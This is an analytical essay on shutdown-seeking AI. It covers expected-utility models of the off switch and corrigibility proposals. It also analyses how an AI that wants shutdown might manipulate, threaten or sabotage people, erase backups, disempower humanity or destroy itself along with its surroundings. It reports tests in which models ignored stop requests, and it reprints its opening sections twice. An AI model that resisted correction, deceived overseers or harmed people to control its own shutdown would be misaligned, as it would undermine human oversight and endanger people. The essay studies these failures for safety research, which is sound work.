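# How an AI that wants to be shut down might use threats, sabotage or destruction to make sure of it

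## What it means for an AI to want its own shutdown

A shutdown-seeking AI is an AI whose only or highest final goal is to be shut down. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and responds to a long-standing worry that a capable AI may resist people who try to turn it off. An AI that wants to be off would have no reason to resist. Critics reply that it would have a reason to make people shut it down, and that it could do so through threats, sabotage or destruction.

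### Goals, expected utility and the off switch

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. For example, a student who wants a degree only to become a doctor has the degree as an instrumental goal, and would lose interest in it if medicine stopped requiring one. Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it acts as if it wanted it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which acts as if it wanted to checkmate its opponent. That description is enough for predicting its moves, whether or not MuZero literally wants anything.

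The usual model of an agent with goals is the expected-utility maximiser. Its utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. To evaluate an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome that might follow by the probability it gives that outcome, and adds the products. Then it takes the action with the highest total.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee. The machine will understand that it fails if someone switches it off on the way, so it acquires the further objective of disabling the switch. As Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the passage at length.

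Suppose the coffee is worth 1 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and the robot estimates a 20 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off first. Disabling the switch would cut that chance to 1 per cent.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- Disable the switch: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

The robot disables the switch even though its utility function contains nothing about survival. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues likewise argue in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that a robot that is, other things equal, indifferent between life and death must still avoid death whenever it would stop the robot from reaching its goal.

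Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and would try to copy itself onto other machines. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) extends the claim to almost any utility function, since an agent can usually score higher by continuing to operate. This pattern is called instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, including staying on.

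*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes how much the argument proves. It objects that an agent may have many final goals at once, including respect for human preferences, so the fact that survival serves one goal doesn't imply that the agent will pursue survival all things considered. I think this is a good objection to the prediction that a typical AI will resist shutdown.

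## What it means for an AI to want its own shutdown

A shutdown-seeking AI is one whose only or highest final goal is its own shutdown. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and it responds to a long-standing worry that a capable AI may resist people who try to turn it off. An AI that wants to be off would have no reason to resist. Critics reply that it would have a reason to make people turn it off, and that it could use threats, sabotage or destruction to do so.

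### Goals, expected utility and the off switch

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. If a student wants a degree only to become a doctor, the degree is an instrumental goal, and the student would lose interest in it if medicine stopped requiring one. Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it acts as if it did. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which acts as if it wanted to checkmate its opponent. We can use that description to predict its moves without settling whether it really wants anything.

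The usual model of an agent with goals is the expected-utility maximiser. Its utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. To evaluate an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome that might follow by the probability it assigns to that outcome, and adds the products. It then takes the action with the highest total.

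In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine with the objective of fetching coffee. The machine will understand that it fails if someone switches it off on the way, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," and so it acquires the further objective of disabling the switch. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes this passage.

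Suppose the coffee is worth 1 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and the robot estimates a 20 per cent chance of being switched off first. Disabling the switch would cut that chance to 1 per cent.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- Disable the switch: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

The robot disables the switch even though its utility function contains nothing about survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) likewise argues that a robot that is indifferent between life and death, other things equal, must still avoid death whenever dying would stop it from reaching its goal.

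Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) extends the claim to almost any utility function, since an agent can usually score higher by continuing to operate. This pattern is called instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, including staying on.

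Thorstad (2026) disputes how much this proves, arguing in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many final goals at once, including respect for human preferences. Survival may serve one of those goals without being what the agent will pursue all things considered. This is a good objection to the forecast that a typical AI will resist shutdown. It is less reassuring about a shutdown-seeking AI, which by definition has a single overriding goal and so has no other goal strong enough to restrain it.

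### Making shutdown the goal

Russell applies his point to "more or less" any objective. Conitzer focuses on the qualification, because at least one objective, being shut down, can't be achieved by staying on for ever. If the robot gets a utility of 1 for being off and 0 for running, and the probabilities stay the same, leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.2 and disabling it has 0.01, so the robot leaves the switch working. But the robot may have a third option, which is to try to cause the press. Thornley calls this option Cause. If influencing its operators in some way would raise the chance of a press to 60 per cent, that option has an expected utility of 0.6, and the robot takes it.

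Let S be the utility of shutdown, R the utility of running on, and p the probability that the shutdown button is pressed. The agent's expected utility is p × S + (1 − p) × R, which equals R + p × (S − R). The agent therefore gains by lowering p if S is less than R, and by raising p if S is greater than R. It is indifferent to p only when S and R are equal. Thornley proves a corresponding theorem for a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers, under conditions that look innocuous.

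Thornley calls an agent shutdown-seeking in any situation where it would reliably choose to cause its own shutdown, whatever its motive. An AI might choose shutdown only as a means to another goal. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot switches itself off for the human's sake if it expects its planned action to harm her and considers her too erratic to judge that action. A shutdown-seeking AI in the strict sense wants shutdown as an end in itself.

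*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an AI that can freely shut itself down, and wants to, as fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working. Advocates of shutdown-seeking AI therefore want to make shutdown hard for it to achieve. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, would withhold shutdown until the AI has done useful work or gained a dangerous capability. Conitzer treats the goal as a failsafe. The AI's first priority is shutdown and its second is ordinary work, but it can shut itself down only if it proves more powerful than its makers expected. Martin, Everitt and Hutter had already suggested a similar failsafe in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in which an agent destroys itself on reaching a certain level of competence instead of improving itself towards superintelligence.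 They warned that such an agent would also be a safety risk.

### Four things a shutdown goal can mean

"Shutdown" can mean more than one thing. Suppose an AI runs on a company's server. A button on the operator's desk cuts the power, but the staff could start the AI again tomorrow from a backup in another building. The actions that would serve the AI's goal depend on which of four things it wants.

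The AI may want the shutdown button to be pressed, whether or not it then shuts down. It could disconnect the wire behind the button and then get someone to press it. Goldstein and Robinson point out that a system rewarded in training every time it presses a shutdown button may come to care only about the button, which gives it an incentive to break the link between pressing and stopping. Conitzer adds that, since the AI would still be running afterwards, it might acquire resources to make sure the button is pressed, or press it many times.

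Or the AI may want its current run to end, meaning the period of operation since someone last started it. The shutdown button is then just one way to end the run, and the quickest is for the AI to kill its own process and discard its working memory. It doesn't care about the backup or a second copy of the program running on another machine.

An AI that wants the system to be off at some moment needs only a brief shutdown. It can save its state to disk, arrange a one-second power cut, and then resume the same work. Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown by compute, the amount of computation the AI is using, so that the AI's goal is to bring its compute below a threshold. A one-second dip would satisfy a literal reading of that goal. They also note that an AI seeking temporary shutdown might want to protect itself while it is off, especially if it has a secondary goal such as making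 paperclips. It could set up cyber defences beforehand to stop anyone from permanently disabling it during that time.

The remaining possibility is that the AI wants never to run again. The backup is then the main obstacle, because staff could use it to restart the AI after a shutdown. The AI therefore has a reason to erase the backup before it stops.

This last goal is permanent shutdown. An AI that wants a run to end, or wants to be off at some moment, needs only a temporary shutdown, which it can often bring about with one act. Permanent shutdown depends on what people do at any time afterward, when the AI can no longer influence them, so it has to take any steps against restarts before it is shut down.

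Goldstein and Robinson mention a stranger possibility, an AI that has learned to maximise the number of times it shuts down. Each restart gives it another chance to do so. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should want shutdown but confuses reward, the score for reaching its goal, with value, its estimate of the reward still to come. Steps towards shutdown have high value, so the agent treats approaching shutdown as rewarding in itself and may stay on to keep approaching it.

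The formal models mostly don't distinguish these goals. In Thornley's model, the agent shuts down immediately after the button is pressed and the decision tree ends there, so the press, the shutdown and the end of the run are a single event. In the model by Soares and colleagues, the agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts once more. In its simplest version, the shutdown utility depends on whether that last action counts as shutting down. Neither model includes a restart, so a theorem about an agent that prefers the branch where the button is pressed doesn't establish what that agent would do about the backup.

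Soares and colleagues admit that shutdown is hard to define even without requiring it to be permanent. If the AI is halfway through constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives, dropping control of the heavy machinery could endanger people nearby, and dismantling the site would keep parts of the AI active for hours or days. Conitzer asks whether the goal should be to press the button or to shut down, since an AI with the second goal might find some terrible way to achieve it. He suggests a possible combination, in which the goal is to press the button and thereby shut down. This solves the problem of the disconnected wire but not that of the backup.

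### Wanting shutdown, allowing it and obeying an order

An AI can permit shutdown without wanting it. Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it, including by turning it off. Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A shutdown-seeking AI fails the second condition by design, because it has a reason to cause the press.

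The off-switch game shows one way an AI might allow its shutdown without wanting it. Suppose a robot has a plan that it thinks is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the human it serves. Going ahead has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it waits and lets her decide, and she judges correctly, only the good plan goes ahead, for an expected value of 5. The robot leaves the switch in her hands because her decision is evidence of whether the plan is good, not because it wants to be off. This result depends on her judgement, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would not want a self-driving car to let a toddler switch it off.

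An order to shut down is different again. Thorstad describes walking his dog, which picks up something unmentionable. The dog would rather eat it than not, but on hearing the command it would rather drop it. Soares and colleagues start from a design with this conditional structure, an AI that pursues its ordinary goals while the button stays unpressed and adopts the goal of shutting down once someone has pressed it. Such an AI isn't shutdown-seeking, or at least its designers don't intend it to be. If shutting down after a press scores higher than the AI expects from its ordinary work, it gains by causing the press, and the conditional goal has turned into a wish for shutdown. If the score is too low, it gains by resisting. (Utility indifference is the attempt to hold the two exactly level.)

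Most tests of current systems concern obedience. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded sessions of computer work and gave them to seven models that could verify who had sent the request. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of terminal tasks and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with developers. Some refusals cited unfinished work, which sounds like Russell's coffee machine, although Biyani and colleagues don't treat stated reasons as proof of motive. In a separate run without verification, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests planted in data it was reading. That makes it easy to stop, but evidence that it wants to stop would require seeing it seek shutdown when nobody had asked.

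If a shutdown-seeking AI has its own off-button, Goldstein and Robinson expect it to "simply push it and be done." To make the AI useful, people have to keep the button from it, so its shutdown depends on their choices. It can do the work they want, plead with them, deceive them, or make its continued operation so harmful that they give in. This leaves open which of these means the AI would use, and what it would do to make sure it stays off.

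## The case that wanting shutdown leads to drastic means

The worry that an AI that wants to be shut down would turn to harmful means goes back at least to 2015, when Soares and colleagues tried to design an agent that would accept being switched off. Their design had a bug that made the agent want to be shut down whenever one number was set too high.

### An agent that pays to be switched off

The agent switches from an ordinary utility function to a shutdown one when somebody presses the button. If it had only the shutdown function, it would behave the same way whether it scored 1 or 1,000 for shutting down and 0 otherwise. In the combined agent, the size of that score matters a great deal, because the agent can compare what it would get after a press with what it would get from its task.

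Suppose the task is worth 0.6 to the agent and shutdown is worth 1. If nobody would press the button unprompted, a scheme that is certain to make them press it raises the agent's utility from 0.6 to 1. The agent will therefore give up as much as 0.4 to carry out the scheme.

Soares and colleagues prove a more general result, in which the agent can only make a press more likely. They consider an action that damages the agent's task but raises the chance of a press, and show that the agent will choose it if the shutdown score is high enough. With S and R as before (R is now the value of the task), write p₀ for the chance of a press if the agent works normally, p₁ for the higher chance if it takes the action, and c for the damage to the task. In their model the agent takes the action if

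(p₁ − p₀) × (S − R) > (1 − p₁) × c

The left side is the gain from the extra chance of shutdown. The right side is the damage, which counts only if the button stays unpressed, because the agent gets no score from its task after a press. If R is still 0.6, S is still 1 and the normal chance of a press is 10 per cent, an action that raises the chance to 50 per cent is worth taking if it does less than 0.32 in damage. An action that raises it to 90 per cent is worth taking even if it completely ruins the task, since its expected utility is 0.9, against 0.64 for working normally. The more likely a scheme is to get the button pressed, the less its damage to the task matters to the agent.

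A strictly shutdown-seeking AI is the extreme case, where R is 0. It has no task of its own that its actions could damage, so any action that raises the chance that the shutdown button is pressed is worth taking to it.

The agent might try to get the button pressed without hurting anybody, by simply asking or by pointing out a real fault in itself. But people install the button so that they can stop a system that behaves badly, and a capable agent can work out that behaving badly will get it stopped. Soares and colleagues therefore warn that the agent "might end up executing intentionally harmful actions" to convince its programmers to press the button. The theorem establishes that the agent will give something up to have the button pressed, but whether harm is the best way to achieve that depends on what else the agent could do.

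The agent can have this incentive even when the two scores look equal. In *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who co-wrote the 2015 paper, describes an enchanted broom that has to fill a cauldron. The broom scores 1 for a full cauldron if the shutdown button is unpressed, and 1 for suspending itself if the button is pressed. But filling a cauldron can go wrong, while suspending itself is easy, so the broom's expected score is higher if the button is pressed. It starts to wonder, "How can I troll the programmers into shutting me down?" Soares gives the same example and explanation in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, a set of lecture slides.

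The best-known popular version is probably *AI "stop button" problem* (Miles, 2017), a lecture on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing. According to Summify's *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, an automated summary of the lecture, a robot sent to fetch a cup of tea gets the same reward whether it fetches the tea or its stop button is pressed. Pressing the button is quicker, so the robot switches itself off at once. If its makers move the button out of reach, it has a reason to manipulate them instead.

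A more recent version of the argument appears in *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, a forum discussion of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It quotes a passage in which an AI that would score better if its shutdown button were pressed has an incentive "to scare the user". According to the passage, this incentive can appear in the middle of a task, because a setback can make the task worth less than shutdown to an AI that started with no preference between them. Soares and colleagues found that even utility indifference, the design meant to keep the two values equal, could lead an agent to commit itself in advance to destructive actions whenever its luck was bad.

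### From a wish for shutdown to a harmful act

The argument doesn't depend on buttons or brooms. In general form it runs as follows.

1. The AI takes whichever option has the highest expected utility.
2. Its utility depends only on whether it shuts down, and perhaps on how soon. Other people's interests don't come into it.
3. It can't simply switch itself off, so it has to reach shutdown by some longer route.
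4. It therefore compares routes only by how surely and how soon each one ends in shutdown.
5. In some situations a harmful route is surer or quicker than every harmless one, and the AI is able to take it.
6. In those situations it takes the harmful route.

The AI could do this without malice. If it wants only to be shut down, it gives no weight to harming other people, so it would accept any amount of harm for a one per cent better chance of shutdown. The same is true of Russell's coffee robot if it cares only about coffee. But if people find the coffee robot dangerous and switch it off, it fails to get the coffee, whereas switching off the shutdown-seeking AI gives it what it wants.

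Some critics of the argument reject its model of the agent. In the discussion under *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, one commenter complains that the 2015 paper covers only expected-utility maximisers and gives weak reasons for the restriction. Another asks why evolution produced animals that fit the theory so badly if it describes capable agents so well, and answers that calculation uses up resources, which the theory ignores. Defenders reply that it is the best theory of rational agents available. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an introduction to the 2015 paper, stresses that the results follow straightforwardly from maximising expected utility and need no exotic assumptions about agents. The results are therefore hard to reject for anyone who accepts that model, but their relevance is uncertain otherwise. The argument can also rest on a weaker premise, because an AI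 that only sometimes compares routes to shutdown by their chance of success could still do something drastic on one of those occasions.

Conitzer would change the goal so that it takes other people into account. He wants a powerful AI to shut down "gracefully and quickly", without influencing the world much, and suggests borrowing from research on AIs that keep their side effects small. He admits that such a goal is hard to specify, and MIRI's talk gives examples of how it could go wrong. An AI told to cure cancer with as little effect on the world as possible might make sure the patient still dies, so that the death statistics stay the same. If the weather a year from now will be different whatever the AI does, it may conclude that it might as well rearrange the atmosphere. It may also trick people into thinking it did nothing.

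Soares and colleagues have a more basic objection to this kind of repair. If designers penalize deception in an AI that has a reason to deceive, the AI has a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception leaves out. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, which a sensible engineer wouldn't do. They want a design in which the AI never starts looking for a way to manipulate people, since even an unsuccessful search means something has already gone wrong. Conitzer's "gracefully" is part of the goal itself, so it isn't quite the penalty they had in mind, but it leaves the AI with the same reason to look for gaps in the wording.

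Other defenders accept that the goal includes no concern for people and try to ensure the AI always has a harmless way to shut down. The forum post *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* proposes puzzles whose solution lets the AI shut itself down, easy enough that it will solve one before it can do anything dangerous. Conitzer would put his AI in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, with an off switch just outside. The sandbox would be weak enough that any AI with a worrying capability could break out and reach the switch. This works only if every dangerous capability has a weaker precursor that is enough for the escape, and the designers have thought of all of them. Conitzer calls his full set of assumptions "rather strong".

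Goldstein and Robinson dispute that harmful means will be the AI's better route to shutdown. They want to place the AI in an environment where the easiest way to get shut down is to do what people ask. If the AI misbehaves anyway, people let it shut down, adjust the environment and start again. They think the objection would be decisive only if someone showed that no such environment was possible, and they doubt that this would be easy to show.

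I think that puts too heavy a burden on the critics. The designers have to make honest work a better route to shutdown than any other the AI might think of, so the critics need to find only one that the designers missed. Starting again is a good response if the first failure is a batch of unpleasant pictures, but not if it is an explosion.

### When each route beats honest work

An AI that can't reach its own switch can work honestly by doing the task and relying on people to shut it down afterwards, as they promised. The value of doing so is the chance that the AI finishes the task multiplied by the chance that people keep their promise, discounted for the wait if the AI is impatient. Long tasks and unreliable employers therefore make all the alternatives more attractive.

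| Route | How it leads to shutdown | When it beats honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and deception | People come to believe that the AI is faulty, dangerous or no longer needed, and turn it off | Convincing them is quicker or surer than finishing the task |
| Threats | People turn it off to prevent harm that it has announced | They believe that it can and will do the harm, and would rather give in than hold out |
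| Actual harm | People turn it off to stop harm that is under way | They can see that the AI is responsible, and turning it off is their quickest remedy |
| Sabotage | The AI damages systems so that people step in | The damage is easy to do, and people respond by turning the AI off instead of repairing the systems and keeping it running |
| Destroying itself together with its surroundings | The AI destroys the machines it runs on, so nobody has to press anything | It has the means of destruction and no equally reliable way to stop that spares other people |
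| Delaying in order to prepare | The AI first removes whatever could make its attempt fail | It loses little by waiting, a failed attempt would be hard to repeat, and people are unlikely to stop the preparations |

Persuasion, threats, harm and sabotage all fail if people refuse to react as the AI hopes, but self-destruction doesn't depend on other people's decisions.

### Destroying itself together with its surroundings

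Goldstein and Robinson themselves warn that an AI might decide the best way to achieve its goal is to destroy itself along with a large part of the population, if it had access to a bomb, for example. They also report a reviewer's suggestion that an AI might regard all its copies as itself and try to destroy the world to make sure they were all gone. Conitzer lists blowing up the world first among the ways the proposal could fail. The Meeseeks post lists killing the operators, killing everyone and destroying the universe among the potential problems, and notes that something similar happened in the cartoon.

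Nobody in this debate thinks that wanting to be shut down is enough to rule out mass killing by an AI. Defenders of the goal think good design can keep mass killing from being the AI's best option.

The harm may also be a by-product of an easier plan. One commenter on the Meeseeks post imagines an AI that converts its operators to a death cult so that they will shut it down. Their doing so is all the AI wants, so it has no reason to stop the cult from spreading to everyone else.

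Whether the bomb is the best option depends partly on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose an AI has an off switch that works 99 per cent of the time and a bomb that works 99.9 per cent of the time. If it could use only one, it would use the bomb. But if the switch fails, the AI is still running, knows that it is, and can try the bomb next. Trying the switch first and the bomb second works about 99.999 per cent of the time, which is better than using the bomb alone. So an AI that can try again has a reason to start with the harmless method, even though it doesn't care about the harm.

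This changes if a failed attempt alerts people and they take the bomb away. The AI then has only one attempt, and because the switch has a 99 per cent chance of working, the bomb is the better choice. Strict security after a failed attempt would be sensible with most dangerous systems, but it gives this one a reason to start with its most destructive method. If people withhold shutdown, creating what Goldstein and Robinson call an unfriendly environment, the AI may have no harmless switch and would then be choosing between the bomb and honest work.

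Designers could stop the AI from choosing the bomb by narrowing its goal. If the AI wants to shut down by pressing the button, as Conitzer suggests, an explosion that leaves the button unpressed would not achieve its goal. But the AI then depends on whoever controls the button, and has more reason to deceive or coerce them.

### Delaying in order to prepare

Conitzer also worries about an AI that could shut itself down but puts it off. It might make major changes in the world to create the best possible conditions for its plan and any backup plans. It might also start other powerful AI systems to make certain that it really had shut down. Until it shuts down, the AI behaves much like any other AI that is gathering power, even though it is doing so in order to shut down.

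Goldstein and Robinson consider the extreme case of an AI that fears it will get only one attempt to shut itself down. If the attempt fails, people may prevent it from ever trying again, so it has some reason to disempower humanity first. They argue that this is a bad plan for the AI because people may notice and block the plan, and a straightforward attempt is more reliable. They add, crediting a reviewer, that people who notice can always let the AI shut down immediately.

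The two replies are in tension. Suppose a straightforward attempt at shutdown has a 90 per cent chance of success, and an attempt to overpower people first has a 30 per cent chance, after which shutdown is certain. If people who catch the AI permanently prevent its shutdown, trying to overpower them gives it a 30 per cent chance of shutdown, so it should make the straightforward attempt. But if people who catch it let it shut down, trying to overpower them is certain to end in shutdown, which makes it the better option. In fairness to Goldstein and Robinson, an AI in that position has no reason to hide what it is doing, so people might well notice and stop it before it had done much damage, but the policy of letting it shut down is reassuring only if they notice early.

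An AI might also delay its shutdown to finish another task, rather than to make its shutdown attempt safer. Conitzer imagines an AI whose training has taught it always to complete every objective. If it is told that shutdown is its top goal and some other task is its second, it may postpone shutdown until it has done the other task as well as it possibly can, perhaps changing the world a great deal in the process.

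Conitzer's oddest case involves evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best evidence that the agent will get what it wants. An AI that follows this theory might reason that other AIs in its position think as it does, so helping them shut down would be evidence that they will help it too. It would then go out into the world to help them before it stops. Conitzer suggests making the goal to shut down "without outside help from other AIs", and thinks that might be enough to prevent this.

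The obvious remedy for delay is to make the AI impatient, which is why Conitzer's formula includes the word "quickly". But impatience has its own drawback. Suppose honest work takes 10 days and has a 95 per cent chance of ending in shutdown, sabotage takes one day and has an 80 per cent chance, and elaborate preparation takes 100 days and has a 99.9 per cent chance. Suppose also that shutdown loses a fixed share of its value for each day the AI waits.

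| Value lost per day | Honest work | Sabotage | Preparation | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.999 | Preparation |
| 1 per cent | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.37 | Honest work |
| 5 per cent | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.01 | Sabotage |

With these figures, honest work is the AI's best option only if the daily loss is between about 0.06 and 1.9 per cent. Below that range, the AI spends three months arranging the world to suit itself, and above it, the AI starts sabotage on the first day. The range would differ for every task, and it would disappear if sabotage were as reliable as honest work.

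## The case that shutdown is a safer goal than others

Defenders of a shutdown goal claim that an AI that wants to be off, in surroundings people have prepared for it, is less dangerous than a similar AI that wants almost anything else, though they don't claim that the goal is safe in every setting. Goldstein and Robinson make this case most fully, and Conitzer turns it into a design for a failsafe.

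### A harmless goal that people don't share

Most proposals for safe AI goals aim at alignment, where the AI's goals match those of the people it serves. Russell, for example, wants machines that try to achieve our goals while staying uncertain about what those goals are. Goldstein and Robinson think an aligned goal is hard to state and hard to reach, because it is tied to what people ultimately care about. They instead propose "beneficial goal misalignment", in which designers give the AI a goal that is probably useless to everybody else but easy to state and easy to reach. An AI that only needs to press a button has little use for money, extra computers or control over people. The designers benefit by making it do useful work before it can reach the button.

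To give a system a goal, designers have to say what they want and then write a reward function, the rule that scores the system's behaviour during training. The second step often goes wrong. In one case, designers wanted a program to stack Lego blocks and rewarded it for the height of the bottom of the second block, so it learned to flip the block over. In another, a program that was supposed to pick up a simulated ball learned to hover its hand in front of the ball, which fooled the people judging it.

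Shutdown looks easier than other goals to define and to train into an AI. Designers can define it, perhaps as computing use below a threshold, and can train for it by putting a button in the training environment and giving a large reward for each press. The same goal also suits any job, whereas a safe goal for making paperclips wouldn't help anyone who wanted an AI to write software.

Training can still give an AI the wrong goal, such as caring only about the button. Goldstein and Robinson point to a possible remedy in work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, which is to make all rewards negative. If the agent loses a point for every moment it runs and loses nothing while it is off, it scores best by stopping at once. This rule doesn't need a button, but it also gives the agent no reason to prefer a button to a bomb, since either would stop the losses.

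The idea reappeared in August 2026 in Slime Mold Time Mold's blog post *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment*. The post starts from a list, kept by DeepMind researchers, of programs that exploited loopholes in their tasks. Several of these programs killed themselves, including one that died at the end of the first level of Road Runner to avoid losing in the second. The post treats such cases as a hint that death is a natural goal to give a machine. They are weak evidence for that, because the Road Runner program died to get a better score and would presumably have stopped if dying no longer helped.

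Slime Mold Time Mold argues more convincingly that designers can test whether an AI wants shutdown by giving it a working switch and seeing whether it uses it. Goldstein and Robinson are more cautious, and admit that their proposal doesn't really help with an AI that behaves well only because it knows it is in a test. Still, an AI that secretly wanted to keep running could fake this wish only by switching itself off. The test is much weaker if the AI expects people to restart it afterwards, as a laboratory testing it probably would.

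### The button in the safe

In Goldstein and Robinson's main example of an unfriendly environment, the designers worry that an AI might learn to hack. They give it the goal of pressing a shutdown button and lock the button in a safe that the AI can open by itself only by cracking cryptographic codes. Then they offer to open the safe once the AI has completed enough tasks.

While the AI can't hack, doing its work is its best way of reaching the shutdown button. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts down, and the designers learn that this version had the skill they feared. Goldstein and Robinson call this a tripwire. Nobody has to watch the AI for signs of hacking, because its goal gives it a reason to trigger the tripwire itself.

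They give other examples. If the danger is internet access, the designers can publish the instructions for shutting down on a website. If it is a robot leaving its room, they can put the shutdown button on the other side of the door. If it is disobedience, they can order the AI not to shut down, so that it can reach its goal only by learning to disobey.

A Slime Mold Time Mold post sums up the design as making the task easier for the AI than shutting itself down, and shutting itself down easier than killing people. The post calls this "Meeseeks alignment" after the creatures in the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, who find existence painful and vanish when they finish the one task they were summoned for. In the cartoon, they are given a task that is too hard and decide it would be easier to kill the man who set it.

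The second gap in this ordering matters more than the first. If the AI finds shutting itself down easier than doing the task, people lose the work, but if it finds killing people easier than shutting itself down, people may die. A more capable AI will find everything easier, so the designers have to make sure that killing people stays harder than shutdown as the AI's abilities grow, even if shutdown becomes easier than the task.

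An obvious objection is that the safe gives the AI a reason to learn to hack. Goldstein and Robinson reply that hacking is useful for most goals, so other AIs would have much the same motive, and that the skill is less dangerous in an AI that will only use it to shut down. Their reply is convincing about how the AI would use the skill, but less convincing about how it would learn it, because the AI could do harm by practising on a hospital's network before it tries the safe.

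The published proposal is more modest than the 2023 draft by Goldstein and Robinson. The draft required the AI to be able to shut down "if, and only if," it developed a dangerous capability. The published paper requires only the "if", since an AI that shuts down early is less useful but no less safe. The draft also claimed that an AI which manipulated people into shutting it down would do them no significant harm. The published paper drops this claim and argues that designers can make manipulation less rewarding than work, for example by making the resulting shutdown slow.

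### Why success would leave nothing more to do

Another advantage that Goldstein and Robinson claim for shutdown concerns entrenchment, in which an agent goes on acting after it seems to have achieved its goal, to remove the remaining chance of failure. They derive it from three assumptions:

1. The AI maximises expected utility.
2. It is "regular", meaning that it gives some probability above zero to anything that might or might not happen.
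3. Its utility depends only on whether it has at least reached its goal, so overshooting costs it nothing.

Suppose an AI wants at least a thousand paperclips. It makes and counts them, and is very confident that it has succeeded, but by the second assumption it can't be certain. It might have miscounted, or its camera might be faulty. Its expected utility is its confidence that there are at least a thousand paperclips, so it makes more in case some of the first batch don't exist. At a million paperclips it might be 99.999 per cent confident, and it would still use any spare resources to reduce the remaining 0.001 per cent of doubt. Eventually it competes with people for those resources, even though it met its small goal long ago.

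Changing the goal helps only partly. An AI that wants exactly a thousand paperclips has no reason to make more, but it may keep counting them forever to make sure. If it wants them by a deadline, it has nothing left to do once the deadline passes, unless it is unsure of the date.

Shutdown differs from other goals because an AI that has shut down can't act. If it entrenches itself at all, it has to do so before it shuts down.

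Goldstein and Robinson also argue that an AI that wants to be shut down has nothing to double-check. The paperclip AI keeps working because it might wrongly believe that it has succeeded. Descartes's cogito, "I think, therefore I am", holds that a thinking being can be certain that it exists, since it has to exist in order to doubt it. If shutdown means that the AI no longer exists, then an AI that is still thinking can be certain that it hasn't shut down, so it can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded.

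This argument depends on how the designers define shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson require that shutdown imply the AI doesn't exist, but they suggest stating the goal as keeping computing use below a threshold. Unless the threshold is too low for any thinking, an AI could be just under it and still wonder whether its meter was accurate. An AI that wants only for the button to be pressed could similarly wonder whether it really had been.

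Even under the strict definition, the AI can use the cogito to establish only whether it has shut down yet. Before it acts, it can still doubt that its attempt will work, and doubt drives entrenchment. Goldstein and Robinson accept that the AI might therefore prepare in dangerous ways, such as by trying to disempower people first.

The value of preparation to the AI depends largely on whether it can try again. Suppose a press of the button works 90 per cent of the time, and a day of preparation would raise this to 99 per cent. With one attempt, the AI will prepare unless it would lose more than about 9 per cent of the value of shutdown by waiting a day. With three independent attempts in quick succession, its chance of success is already 99.9 per cent without preparation, so it will press at once if it would lose more than about 0.1 per cent by waiting. Designers can therefore remove most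 of the temptation to prepare by allowing repeated attempts. Repeated attempts don't help with an AI that worries about what happens after it is off. Slime Mold Time Mold notes that an AI that wanted only to sleep might kill everybody so that nobody could wake it, and an AI that wants permanent shutdown has a similar worry about being restarted.

### Two sandboxes with a button between them

Conitzer notes that ordinary off switches work only if people notice that an AI has become too capable and are then willing to turn it off. People may misjudge the AI, or may not want to give up what it earns them. An AI whose main goal is shutdown would itself notice that it had become too capable and turn itself off. He compares such an AI to a safety valve that opens when the pressure reaches a certain level.

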